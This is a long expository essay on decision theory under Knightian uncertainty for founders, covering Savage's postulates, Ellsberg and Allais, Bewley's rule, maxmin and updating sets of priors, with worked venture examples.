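Suppose the software developer has to name prices for two tickets, one that pays €1 if her company succeeds and one that pays €1 if it fails. A bookmaker may then sell her either ticket or buy it from her at the price she named. A set of trades that loses her money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. If she names 70 cents for success and 50 cents for failure, the bookmaker sells her both tickets for €1.20 and she gets back only €1. If she names 20 cents for success and 50 cents for failure, the bookmaker buys both tickets for 70 cents and she has to pay him €1. She can avoid a Dutch book only if her two prices sum to €1.

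A similar argument supports Bayes' rule. Recall that the developer gave a successful trial a probability of 0.28, and a successful trial with strong demand 0.12, so she should move to about 0.43 after a success. Suppose she is instead willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays €1 if demand is strong, with her money back if the trial fails. The bookmaker sells her this ticket. He also buys from her, for 12 cents, a ticket that pays €1 if the trial succeeds and demand is strong. Finally, he sells her, for 16.8 cents, a ticket that pays 60 cents if the trial succeeds. Her gains and losses in cents are:

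| | Refundable ticket | Ticket she sold | Ticket on the trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial succeeds, demand strong | +40 | −88 | +43.2 | −4.8 |
| Trial succeeds, demand weak | −60 | +12 | +43.2 | −4.8 |
| Trial fails | 0 | +12 | −16.8 | −4.8 |

The mathematics is right, but the argument assumes that she must be willing to buy and sell each ticket at the same price. Suppose she will pay at most 10 cents for the ticket on success and won't sell it for less than 40. For the ticket on failure, she will pay at most 60 cents and won't sell for less than 90. If she buys both tickets, she spends at most 70 cents and collects €1. If she sells both, she receives at least €1.30 and pays out €1. The bookmaker can't guarantee her a loss, even though she has no single probability of success.

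Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt obliged to take one side of every bet. John Kay, in *Radical Uncertainty*, adds that rational people don't bet on most things, partly because whoever offers the bet probably knows more. Founders are rarely asked to name a price at which they would bet against their own company.

However, the developer can't refuse every choice, because not resigning means keeping her job, which also has consequences. The betting argument doesn't prove that she needs a single probability, but without one, she still needs another way to decide.

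### What Savage proved

In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage argues from a person's preferences between acts, so his argument doesn't need a bookmaker. He lays down seven postulates for these preferences. The first is that the person can rank any two acts, if only as equally good, and that her rankings don't form a cycle. Economists call the first half of this postulate completeness.

The second postulate is based on what Savage called the sure-thing principle. His example is a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was, so he should buy now, even though he doesn't know who will win. More formally, if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states should not affect which act a person prefers.

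Two other postulates separate beliefs from tastes. Learning which state has occurred should not change which consequences she prefers, and the size of a prize should not change which event she would rather bet on. The remaining postulates are more technical. One guarantees that she can divide the world into events as improbable as she likes, for example by tossing a coin many times.

We can also use coin tosses to turn a preference into a number. Suppose the developer thinks a coin is fair, so that all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses are equally likely. We offer her a prize and let her choose which event must happen for her to win it. If she prefers strong demand to a list of 204 sequences, but prefers a list of 205 sequences to strong demand, her probability of strong demand is between 0.199 and 0.201. More tosses could narrow this range further.

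Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven postulates chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with exactly one probability for each event. She need not calculate anything or be aware of the numbers.

If every rational person chooses like this, Friedman was right to dismiss Knight's distinction, and a founder should treat a new venture like a roulette bet for which she supplies the odds. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* notes that risk and uncertainty become indistinguishable on the subjective view of probability. LeRoy and Singell, whom Kay quotes, went further, saying that denying subjective probabilities means denying that people can choose consistently among lotteries.

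Vlad Tarko favors the Bayesian approach but doesn't go as far as Friedman. In a 2013 paper discussed in Nintil's *Jousting with the Knightian knights*, he argues that probabilities describe what a person knows and that Knight was wrong to accept so few ways of measuring them. But he adds that every probability depends on background assumptions. A founder who is unsure of these can give them probabilities too, but only by making further assumptions, so some uncertainty always remains.

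Friedman's conclusion also needs more than Savage's theorem, which only establishes what follows if a person's preferences satisfy the postulates. To show that Knight's distinction is empty, we would also have to show that a rational person's preferences must satisfy them. Zappia's *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* discusses economists who never accepted this requirement and whose best-known counterexample involves an urn.

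### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and you choose between bets that pay €100 for certain colours.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | €100 | nothing | nothing |
| Bet 2 | nothing | €100 | nothing |
| Bet 3 | €100 | nothing | €100 |
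| Bet 4 | nothing | €100 | €100 |

Most people prefer bet 1 (red) to bet 2 (black), and bet 4 (black or yellow) to bet 3 (red or yellow). No single set of probabilities fits both choices. To prefer bet 1, a person must think red more likely than black. To prefer bet 4, she must think black more likely than red, since yellow wins in both bets 3 and 4. Changing how much she values €100 doesn't remove the conflict, because all the bets have the same prize.

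These choices violate the sure-thing principle. Adding a €100 payout on yellow turns bet 1 into bet 3 and bet 2 into bet 4, so anyone who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 should also prefer bet 3 to bet 4. People seem to prefer bets with known odds. Bet 1 wins with probability 1/3 and bet 4 with probability 2/3, while the chances of winning bets 2 and 3 depend on the unknown mixture.

Ellsberg's other well-known example has two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the mixture in the other is unknown. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, report that most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but many would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture, whatever the colour. If their choices reflected a single probability for each event, they would have to believe that both red and black are less likely in the unknown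 urn than in the known one, which is impossible because the two probabilities in each urn must sum to one.

A Bayesian may suspect that people dislike unknown odds because they worry about being cheated. Binmore and two colleagues found very little such dislike in a 2012 experiment, and he thinks the crucial factor is whether subjects can suspect the experimenter of manipulating the draw. But he doesn't claim that this vindicates expected utility, which seems to perform reasonably well only if researchers also exclude people who fail some other test of rationality.

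A Bayesian may also say that people who prefer the known urn are making a mistake. The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out that you can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in the unknown urn. You then win with probability 1/2 whatever the mixture is, so the unknown urn need not be worse than the known one. This is a good reply about urns, but a founder can't use it, because she can put her money into the venture or keep it but usually has no way to bet on weak demand.

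Gilboa and colleagues say that many people keep their preference for known odds even after someone explains the sure-thing principle to them. That doesn't prove they are rational, since people can also persist in mistakes. But the people in Ellsberg's examples can give a reason for their choices, and a Bayesian needs to explain what is wrong with that reason without assuming the sure-thing principle.

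### Does a founder need evidence for her prior?

Gilboa and colleagues think that consistency is the wrong test of a rational belief. They describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he updates by Bayes' rule and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to recognise his talent. He may satisfy all of Savage's postulates even though he is deluded. Alvarez and Parker's dogmatic founders, who are certain of a wrong estimate and never revise it, would also pass the consistency test.

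They also argue that a person can be rational without assigning a single probability to every event. Suppose you have tossed one coin 1,000 times and seen 500 heads. A stranger then hands you another coin that you know nothing about. You might give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, but you have evidence for only one of those figures. Using a more detailed list of states to record how much evidence you have doesn't solve the problem, because you then need a prior over the longer list.

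A coin has two similar sides, but Gilboa and colleagues point out that most real decisions don't have this kind of symmetry. If a Martian who knew nothing about life on Earth were asked whether a war was coming, it would be irrational for him to answer 50%. A founder who tries to start from ignorance has the same difficulty. If she divides demand into strong and weak and treats them equally, strong demand gets a probability of 1/2. If she divides it into strong, moderate and weak, the probability of strong demand falls to 1/3, even though she has learned nothing about her customers.

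Founders usually know enough not to treat all possibilities alike, but not enough to calculate a probability. Gilboa and colleagues think it can then be more rational to admit this than to choose a number. They single out completeness, the postulate that a founder must have a preference between any two options, because unlike Savage's other main postulates, it gives her no basis for forming one. Transitivity, for example, gives her a reason to prefer A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C.

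Savage considered allowing some acts to be incomparable. He thought this would probably "prove a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. Truman Bewley later developed a theory that allows incomparable acts, in which a person can hold several priors at once.

Gilboa and colleagues are convincing about belief, since a founder who says that her chance of success is exactly 0.40 is claiming more than her evidence supports. It's less clear that she is wrong to use 0.40 to make a decision, as long as she remembers that the number is arbitrary. She has to do something, and 0.40 may lead her to the same choice as a more cautious method. The objection matters most when another number that is just as easy to defend would change her decision.

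### Is a new venture a small world?

Savage did not think people could apply his theory to everything. In principle, the theory requires a person to consider every possible state of the world and choose one plan for the rest of her life. He called this "utterly ridiculous", and said nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess this way. He recommended the theory for what he called small worlds, problems simple enough for someone to think through all the possibilities in advance. He could not give general rules for choosing a small world, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

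In Binmore's account, a decision maker in a small world might find her prior by imagining each piece of evidence she could receive, asking what she would then believe, and adjusting her answers until they are consistent. For example, the developer might say that her probability of strong demand is 0.2 now, would be 0.5 after a successful trial, and would still be 0.2 after a failed one. These answers are inconsistent. If she gives the trial a 28% chance of success, her probability now should be 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2, or about 0.28. She might decide that she is too pessimistic now, or that a failure would discourage her more than she thought. The prior comes at the end of this process, and Bayes' rule saves her from remembering all her answers.

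The developer could do this for a trial with ten clinics, but hardly for the whole company. If ten yes-or-no questions matter to her, such as whether a rival will enter or whether a key employee will leave, there are 1,024 possible combinations of answers. With thirty questions there are more than a billion, and she may still have left out the question that matters most.

A new venture is therefore a large world, but it contains some small ones. Supporters of Bayesian entrepreneurship can reasonably say that a founder's theory of value helps her find them, because she can use it to choose a few hypotheses worth testing, then form priors and update them. But she can't use Savage's theory to check whether she has picked the right hypotheses. Much of what Knight called judgment may consist of making that choice.

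### Can we infer a founder's prior from what she does?

A Bayesian may reply that there is no need to ask where priors come from, because the founder either invests or doesn't, and her decision shows what she believes.

Take the venture that costs €1 million and returns €4 million if demand is strong. If the founder maximises expected profit and invests, she must give strong demand a probability of at least 0.25, but we can't tell from her decision whether it is 0.26 or 0.99. An investor who declines reveals only that his probability is at most 0.25.

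Even this bound depends on what she expects to gain. If she expects a return of €10 million, she would invest at any probability above 0.10. If she would pay €200,000 for the pleasure of running her own company, the bound for the original venture falls from 0.25 to 0.20. And if she invests because she always picks the option with the best possible result, we cannot infer any probability from her decision. We can infer a bound from her choice only if we already assume she maximises expected utility, which the critics dispute.

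More choices would give a better estimate. If she would invest for a return of €2.5 million but not for €2.4 million, her probability is between 0.40 and 0.42. But founders don't usually get a series of nearly identical offers. Savage saw a similar difficulty in experiments. If a hot man can have a swim, a shower or a glass of beer and takes the swim, we can't then find out whether he preferred the shower to the beer. Savage described a way around this, in which the man ranks all three and then gets the higher-ranked of two drawn at random, but nobody can do this with real companies.

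Gilboa and colleagues make the same point about Mary, who leaves her job for another one. We don't know whether she was thinking about her salary, her colleagues, her chances of promotion or something else, so we don't know which states to put in the model. If we tried to include everything, we would soon need to observe an impractical number of choices. Suppose a founder has only two acts, investing and not investing, and each can end in a gain, a loss or neither. A state specifies the outcome of each act, so there are nine states. Savage's theory covers every possible assignment of the three outcomes to those nine states, which makes 19,683 acts and more than 193 million pairs of acts to compare, and we have seen the founder choose from only one of those pairs.

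Savage also found that a person's choices can be perfectly consistent and still suggest the wrong probability. Suppose the developer gives strong demand a probability of 0.2, and some shares in a dental supplier will be worth €100 if demand is strong and €50 if it is weak. On average, the shares are worth €60 to her. A ticket that wins the shares if demand is strong is worth 0.2 × €100, or €20. A ticket that wins them with a one-in-three chance unrelated to demand is also worth €20, a third of €60. She doesn't care which ticket she gets, so an observer who assumes the shares have a fixed value would conclude that her probability of strong demand is 1/3. Savage thought people would rarely be misled in this way, but he couldn't find a practical test for it and called this "ground for caution".

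If we could observe enough of an entrepreneur's choices, we could work out the exact probability she assigns to an event. That would help an economist describe her, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to invest, because she can't learn what she believes from a decision she hasn't made yet. Gilboa and colleagues say that in a new situation a rational person thinks about the probabilities first and forms her preferences afterwards.

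Savage has a partial answer. He wanted to use his postulates to base complicated decisions on simpler ones. The developer may not know whether to found the company, but she may know whether she would rather stake a prize on strong demand or on a given result from a series of coin tosses. She can then use the resulting probability in the harder decision. This is useful if she has a definite answer to the simpler question, but if she can't say whether strong demand is more or less likely than two heads in a row, she can't use the method to determine whether the probability of strong demand exceeds the break-even value of 0.25.

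### Advice or description?

Åstebro and colleagues classify Bayesian entrepreneurship as a version of subjective expected utility, which means that it inherits the theory's problems. Their first objection concerns the independence axiom, a close relative of the sure-thing principle for cases in which the probabilities are known. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the standard counterexample. In a common version, people choose between these lotteries:

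| | €5 million | €1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 100% | |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. But C and D are A and B with an 89% chance of €1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, making the same change to both options shouldn't affect which one a person prefers, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. A founder who gives extra weight to certainty, or to a small chance of a fortune, may therefore make choices that her beliefs alone don't explain.

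Åstebro and colleagues also object that the theory ignores the source of uncertainty. Under the theory, a founder who gives her pilot a 50% chance of success should be equally happy to stake a prize on the pilot or on a fair coin toss. Ellsberg's examples suggest that many people aren't indifferent between known and unknown odds. Someone might also prefer to bet on her own skill. An economist who ignores this may conclude that a founder is optimistic when she prefers one kind of uncertainty to another.

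Their remaining objection is that the theory doesn't explain where contrarian priors come from. Bayesian entrepreneurship begins with a founder who believes in something others dismiss, but Bayes' rule only describes how she should update that belief when she gets new evidence.

The usual defence is that the theory is meant as advice. Savage knew that people often violate his postulates, and said he mainly wanted to use them "to police my own decisions for consistency". According to Binmore, Savage gave inconsistent answers to Allais's problem and changed them when somebody pointed this out. On this view, Allais's and Ellsberg's results do not refute the theory, just as people's mistakes in sums do not refute arithmetic.

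This defence answers the first two objections fairly well, although researchers still disagree about whether a rational person should ignore the difference between known and unknown odds. It answers the third much less well, because someone without a prior can't follow the advice to start from her prior, and someone who is certain of success for no good reason is already following it. Economists also can't use this defence when they use the model to explain what founders actually do, as with Zappos.

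Bayesians outside economics often give a better answer by asking for evidence. Binmore does not object when statisticians use a prior because similar priors have worked well in similar cases. Someone who opens a restaurant can look up how many restaurants survive and adjust the figure for her location and experience, but her rivals can look it up too. If Knight was right that competition eliminates profit when everyone knows the odds, the priors that are easiest to justify are also the least likely to earn a founder a profit.

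A founder with a less conventional idea may be able to defend a range of probabilities but no single figure. If her evidence rules out anything below 0.3, she doesn't need a single figure to decide to invest in the €1 million venture, because every probability she takes seriously is above the break-even point of 0.25. But if she can defend anything from 0.1 to 0.4, whether she invests depends on which number she picks, and Savage's postulates don't determine which one she should pick.

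## What changes when the entrepreneur holds a set of probabilities?

A founder whose evidence fits any probability of strong demand from 0.1 to 0.4 can treat every figure in that range as a possible prior instead of picking one. Economists call this range a set of priors. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) gives the example of an untested coin, whose chance of heads a person might put anywhere between 45% and 55%.

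If investing is worthwhile under some of the founder's priors but not others, she needs a rule for deciding whether to invest. Economists have proposed several, and she may quit a venture under one rule that she would continue under another.

### Bewley's rule

The Yale economist Truman Bewley, in *Knightian Decision Theory*, asked in 1986 what is left of Savage's theory without completeness, the postulate that a person can rank any two options. He kept the other standard axioms and found that such a person compares options like this:

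f is better than g if and only if E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every prior p in the set P

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of option f under the prior p. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) uses the name unanimity rule, because a panel of experts with different priors would have to agree on the ranking. The rule is the same as Savage's if the set contains only one prior, but if it contains several, she can't rank some pairs of options. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, point out that the size of the set therefore measures both how much ambiguity she perceives and how incomplete her preferences are.

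The founder still has to choose when she can't rank her options. Bewley added an assumption he called inertia, under which she leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior in her set.

Suppose a ticket pays €1 if demand is strong. If her probabilities of strong demand range from 0.10 to 0.40, she would buy the ticket for less than 10 cents and sell it for more than 40 cents. At prices in between, she does nothing. The bookmaker in the earlier betting example could not guarantee himself a profit on these terms, so the betting argument gives her no reason to narrow her range.

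A bolder founder might act whenever at least one prior in her set favours a move. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) discusses such preferences, called justifiable preferences, which rank every pair of options but may violate transitivity. Suppose she signs up for the €1 million venture because she expects to make €0.6 million at a prior of 0.40. The next day, before the money is due, someone offers to release her for €100,000. She can justify paying that too, since at a prior of 0.10 she expects to lose €0.6 million. She then has no venture and €100,000 less than she started with. This can't happen to a founder who follows Bewley's rule with inertia, because each move she makes is an improvement under every prior.

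With a set of priors, a person's confidence in an estimate, which Knight remarked on, can also affect the decision in a way it could not with a single prior. Lopomo and colleagues build the set in a common way. A person has a best estimate π but trusts it only to the degree 1 − ε, so the set contains every prior of the form (1 − ε)π + επ′, where π′ can be any probability. Suppose two founders both estimate the chance of strong demand at 0.4. One trusts the estimate to the degree 0.9, so her range is 0.36 to 0.46. The other trusts it to the degree 0.5, so his range is 0.20 to 0.70. The venture breaks even at 0.25, so she invests because her whole range is above that point, and he doesn't because part of his range is below it.

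### The venture and the pilot again

In the earlier illustration, a pilot succeeds with probability 0.8 if demand is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Suppose the founder's priors for strong demand now range from 0.10 to 0.40. Her expected payoff ranges from a loss of €0.6 million to a gain of €0.6 million, so she stays out. After one successful pilot, her probabilities of strong demand range from 0.23 to 0.64. The lowest is still below the break-even point of 0.25, so she continues to stay out. After a second success, they range from 0.44 to 0.83, all above break-even, and she invests.

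She can compare whole plans before she runs any pilots. The table shows her expected profit from each plan, before subtracting the cost of testing. Each figure changes linearly with the prior, so we only need to check the two ends of its range.

| Plan | Prior of 0.10 | Prior of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Invest at once | −€0.60 million | €0.60 million |
| Run one pilot, invest if it succeeds | −€0.03 million | €0.78 million |
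| Run two pilots, invest if both succeed | €0.11 million | €0.71 million |

Only the last plan is better than staying out under every prior. She will adopt it if the two pilots together cost less than about €110,000. If she runs the second only after the first succeeds, each can cost up to about €82,000. A single pilot is worthless to her, because she would stay out whatever the result.

Staying out and investing immediately are both worse than the two-pilot plan under every prior in her range, so she can discard them. But she can't rank the two pilot plans, because one pilot is better at a prior of 0.40 and two are better at 0.10. Lopomo and colleagues distinguish a maximal option, which no other option beats under every prior, from an optimal one, which beats or equals all the others under every prior. Both pilot plans are maximal, but neither is optimal. Inertia leads her to choose the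 two-pilot plan only because staying out is the status quo and the one-pilot plan doesn't beat it under every prior.

The lower end of her range determines how much evidence she needs. If it were 0.03, two successful pilots would not make the plan worthwhile, but three would. If her range included zero, no number of successful pilots would persuade her, since a prior of zero stays at zero whatever she sees. Bewley's founder can therefore be cautious and still test her ideas, but only if she rules out a probability of zero before she starts.

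### Who innovates?

Bewley (1989), in *Market Innovation and Entrepreneurship*, used this theory to explain who innovates. He defined uncertainty aversion as a reluctance to take on new risks that nobody can evaluate, and concluded that innovation is the natural domain of individual investors with unusually low uncertainty aversion.

Suppose two investors have ranges for the probability of success that are both centred on 0.30, one from 0.27 to 0.33 and the other from 0.10 to 0.50. Only the first would invest in the €1 million venture, even though she is no more optimistic on average. In Bayesian entrepreneurship, by contrast, the founder invests because she believes in the idea more than others do. A decision to invest fits both accounts, but the founder's other choices could help to tell them apart. An optimist about one idea has no special reason to invest in different ones, while someone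 with little uncertainty aversion should be readier than most people to enter any new field.

Bewley also argued that the aversion is worse when people take on a risk together. If partners share the profit equally and each can refuse, the venture must be worthwhile under every prior that any of them holds. Suppose each potential partner has an even chance, independent of the others, of holding a range of probabilities entirely above 0.25. A single investor goes ahead half the time, but a group of five only one time in 32. They might do better if the most willing partner took on more of the risk and paid the others a fixed amount, which is roughly what Knight's entrepreneur does for workers.

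He also concluded that new insurance markets for such risks are hard to start, because many people have to overcome their aversion at the same time. Suppose the founder wants cover that pays €1 if demand is weak. Her probability of weak demand runs from 0.60 to 0.90, so if she cares only about expected profit, she will pay at most 60 cents. An insurer with the same range will accept no less than 90 cents. So they don't trade, even though they have the same information and neither is cheating. This explanation of missing insurance is closer to Knight's own than LeRoy and Singell's is. A founder who badly needed cover would pay more than 60 cents, so the market should fail mainly where the ranges are wide.

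### Maxmin and the founder who has already started

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, maxmin expected utility, ranks options that Bewley's leaves unranked. The founder works out the expected utility of each option under every prior, notes the worst figure for each, and picks the option whose worst figure is highest:

f is better than g if and only if min E_p[u(f)] > min E_p[u(g)], with each minimum taken over the set P

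The statistician Abraham Wald used the maxmin rule before Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it axioms in 1989. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) mentions later work that treats maxmin as a "cautious completion" of Bewley's rule, in which a person keeps every ranking that holds under all her priors and favours an option with a certain result when she can't rank it against an uncertain one.

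The two rules usually lead to the same decision for a founder who has not yet started. Staying out is worth zero under every prior, so an option beats it under every prior exactly when the option's value under the worst prior is above zero. With the four plans in the table, a maxmin founder also picks the two-pilot plan.

Now suppose she has already started the company and must pay another €1 million to continue. As before, continuing will bring in €4 million if demand is strong and nothing if it is weak, and her probabilities of strong demand still range from 0.10 to 0.40. If she quits, she gets nothing more. Under maxmin she quits, because at the prior of 0.10 she expects to lose €0.6 million by continuing. Under Bewley's rule with inertia she pays, because continuing is now the status quo and quitting is worse at the prior of 0.40.

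The money she has already spent plays no part in the calculation, even if she appears to be throwing good money after bad. Outside the company she acts on the most pessimistic probability in her set, and inside it on the most optimistic. She still responds to evidence, and quits when a single failed pilot lowers the top of her range to 0.16.

Bewley assumes that there is a status quo, but the entrepreneur's beliefs and possible profits don't determine which option it is. Continuing seems to be the status quo if the company pays its staff every month unless she closes it, but quitting might be if her board must vote to release the next million. Two economists could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about what she will do, because they disagree about which option is the status quo.

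*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) models an even stronger attachment to the status quo, in which a person leaves it only if the worst case for the alternative is better than the best case for the status quo. If the status quo is certain, she makes the same choices as under Bewley's rule. If it is uncertain, she may turn down obvious improvements. Suppose a supplier offers our founder a change to her product that adds €50,000 to her profit whether demand is strong or weak. Under Bewley's rule she accepts, because she is €50,000 better off under every prior. Under the stronger rule she compares the worst case with the change, −€0.55 million, to the best case without it, €0.6 million, and refuses. She has failed to notice that the two figures belong to different priors. The stronger rule is hard to defend as advice, but it might describe some founders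 who won't change a plan.

### Search under risk and under ambiguity

Maxmin and the Bayesian model also differ on how long to search. In *Search and Knightian Uncertainty*, Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki (2004) studied an unemployed worker who receives wage offers and accepts the first one above a minimum. They found that more risk raises this minimum, so she searches longer, while more ambiguity lowers it, so she stops sooner.

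The same reasoning applies to a founder looking for a strategy. Suppose she has one worth €5 million and can pay €1 million to discover what another is worth, keeping the first if the second is worse. If the new strategy is equally likely to be worth €4 million or €6 million, she has an even chance of gaining €1 million. Her expected gain of €0.5 million is less than the cost of searching, so she stops. If the new strategy is equally likely to be worth €2 million or €8 million, the average is the same but the risk is greater. Because she can ignore the bad result, the extra risk raises her expected gain to €1.5 million, half of the possible €3 million, so she searches.

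Now suppose she knows only that the probability of the €8 million strategy lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Under maxmin, she evaluates another attempt using the lowest probability, 0.3. Her expected gain is then 0.3 × €3 million = €0.9 million, which is less than the attempt costs, so she stops.

Whether "uncertainty" encourages exploration therefore depends on the kind of uncertainty. The result also depends on the founder being cautious. Under Bewley's rule, she would still stop if the strategy in hand were the status quo, but she would continue if searching were the status quo, because another attempt is worth €2.1 million at the probability of 0.7.

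### Bulls, bears and the growth of an industry

A person with a set of priors can also judge options by the best case. *Entrepreneurial Innovation* (Rigotti, Ryan and Vaithianathan, 2001) models an economy with two types of people. Everyone has the same information, which only sets upper and lower limits on the probabilities. "Bulls" judge every option by the best prior within these limits, while "bears" use the worst, as under maxmin. Each firm has one owner and one worker, and anyone may start a firm or work for someone else. If the firm earns too little, the worker doesn't receive the full wage.

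In one model, firms using a new technology go through three phases as people learn how likely it is to succeed. To see why, suppose a firm earns €200,000 if the technology works and €40,000 if it doesn't, while a secure job elsewhere pays €50,000. The firm's worker gets an agreed wage if the technology works and the €40,000 if it fails.

| Probability that the technology works | Wage a bear would require | Who starts firms |
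|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.90 | €240,000 | Bulls, employing bulls |
| 0.25 to 0.60 | €80,000 | Bulls, employing bears |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | €62,000 | Bears as well as bulls |

In the first row, no firm can afford a bear, because the wage would exceed its revenue even if the technology worked. Two bulls can still start a firm together and share the expected income of €184,000 equally. Rigotti and colleagues call such firms entrepreneurial. In the second row, a bull who hires a bear expects to keep €72,000, more than the €68,000 from sharing with another bull. In this corporate phase, adoption speeds up because bulls who were working for other bulls are free to start their own firms. In the third row, even a bear expects to make about €62,000 as an owner, so bears start firms too. Rigotti and colleagues call these firms bureaucratic. The slow start followed by rapid growth produces the familiar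 S-shaped adoption curve of a new technology.

Unlike a theory of lone founders, the model explains why an idea may fail to get started even though the founder has the money, because no worker shares her optimism enough to join at a wage she can afford.

As evidence of optimism, Rigotti and colleagues cite a New Zealand survey in which founders gave their own businesses a 75.7% chance of surviving five years, though only 42.5% of ventures started there in 1988 and 1989 had lasted that long. The survey only partly fits the model. Founders were also too optimistic about similar start-ups, but much less so than about their own. In the model, an optimist (a "bull") should be equally optimistic about both if the information is equally vague, so the founders' extra optimism about their own businesses needs another explanation, such as a belief in their own ability.

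### How should she update a set?

The simplest way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately, as in the pilot example. Rigotti, Ryan and Vaithianathan note in *Ambiguity Aversion, Innovation and Investment Bubbles* that researchers have not agreed on the best method, and that a common complaint about this one is that it preserves too much ambiguity.

The founder's initial odds of strong demand are 1 to 9 at the bottom of her range and 2 to 3 at the top, which is six times as high. Each successful pilot multiplies both odds by 8/3, so the top stays six times as high however many pilots she runs. The two probabilities eventually converge, because both approach one or zero, but they can move apart at first. Her range is 0.30 wide before the first pilot and 0.41 wide after it succeeds. If she begins by allowing every probability from zero to one, no amount of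 evidence will narrow her range.

New evidence can even make her less certain whatever it turns out to be, an effect called dilation. Suppose she is confident that the probability of strong demand is exactly 0.5, so she expects to make €1 million from the venture. She then asks a consultant whether demand is strong. She knows only that his answer has a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 of being correct, whether demand is strong or weak. If he says it is strong, her range for the probability of strong demand becomes 0.2 to 0.9. If he says it is weak, her range becomes 0.1 to 0.8. Both ranges include the break-even point, so if staying out is the status quo, she stays out whatever he says, although she would have invested if she hadn't asked him. But if she treats her earlier plan to invest as the status quo, she still invests, because staying out is not better at every probability in her range.

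Under maxmin, updating each prior separately can make her reverse a plan that she has good reason to keep. Suppose records show a one-in-three chance that dentists will be the main buyers of her new scanner. The other two-thirds is divided, in proportions she doesn't know, between vets being the main buyers and a large company buying her out before the launch. She will choose between building the dentists' version and the vets' version only after learning whether the buyout will happen. She gets €3 million from a buyout or from building the right version, and nothing from building the wrong one.

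Before the news, she prefers to plan for vets. That plan pays if there is a buyout or if vets are the main buyers, which together have a probability of exactly 2/3, so it is worth €2 million under every prior. Planning for dentists may be worth as little as €1 million, because the chance of a buyout may be zero. Then she hears that there will be no buyout. The probability that dentists are the main buyers now lies between 1/3 and 1, and for vets it lies between 0 and 2/3. At worst, planning for dentists is now worth €1 million and planning for vets nothing, so she switches to dentists.

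The news itself gave her no reason to switch. Planning for vets was safe before the news only because her ignorance about vets and her ignorance about the buyout cancelled out, and now they don't. If she foresees that she will switch, she would pay up to €1 million to commit to the version for vets before she hears about the buyout. A Bayesian who decides alone never has a reason to pay to avoid free information. Maxmin can create such a reason, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to combine it with the advice to test early and often.

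The problem doesn't arise in the pilot example because the lowest prior is the worst one at every stage. Economists can also avoid it by enlarging the set of priors until the plan and the later choice agree. In the scanner example, however, the larger set would have to include probabilities other than one in three for dentists, even though the founder's records support that figure.

This reversal doesn't happen under Bewley's rule. Under each prior, the version for vets is better after the news if and only if it was better before. Because she couldn't rank the two plans before the news, she can't rank the two versions after it.

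Rigotti and colleagues prefer an alternative from the statistician Glenn Shafer. They illustrate it with a technology that succeeds in either 20% or 70% of attempts. Each rate has a probability of at least 0.1, and the remaining 0.8 could belong to either, so the expected success rate lies between 0.25 and 0.65. Suppose the first attempt fails. The probability of a failure is 0.8 under the low rate and 0.3, or 3/8 as much, under the high rate. Shafer's method treats the failure as a second source of information that supports the low rate with weight 5/8 and leaves 3/8 open. Combining the two sources and discarding the part where they conflict gives the low rate a probability of at least 0.64 and the high rate at least 0.04. Only 0.32 remains open, and the expected success rate now lies between 0.22 and 0.38.

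If the next attempt succeeds and the following one fails, the expected success rate lies between about 0.33 and 0.38. A Bayesian would regard two failures and one success as bad news on balance here, and the top of the range has fallen a long way. But the bottom has risen from 0.25 to 0.33, because there is much less ambiguity. A cautious investor who needs an expected success rate of 0.3 would have stayed out at the start but would invest now. Rigotti and colleagues use this to explain investment bubbles such as the technology boom of the late 1990s. Entrepreneurs, who look at the best case, become less excited, while the more conservative people who supply capital and labour become less afraid. The boom ends when enough bad news accumulates.

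The explanation is ingenious because it doesn't require anyone to be foolish or misinformed, but it relies heavily on Shafer's method. If the same investor had updated each prior separately, both ends of her range would have fallen after the three attempts, to about 0.23 and 0.61, and she would have stayed out.

### Does Bayesian entrepreneurship survive?

Gans applies Bewley's model to Bayesian entrepreneurship. He concludes that the key predictions of Bayesian entrepreneurship about experimentation, venture financing and strategic choice still hold under Knightian uncertainty, although founders face harder decisions. He also finds the model consistent with the three pillars of differing beliefs, stronger priors among entrepreneurs and Bayesian updating.

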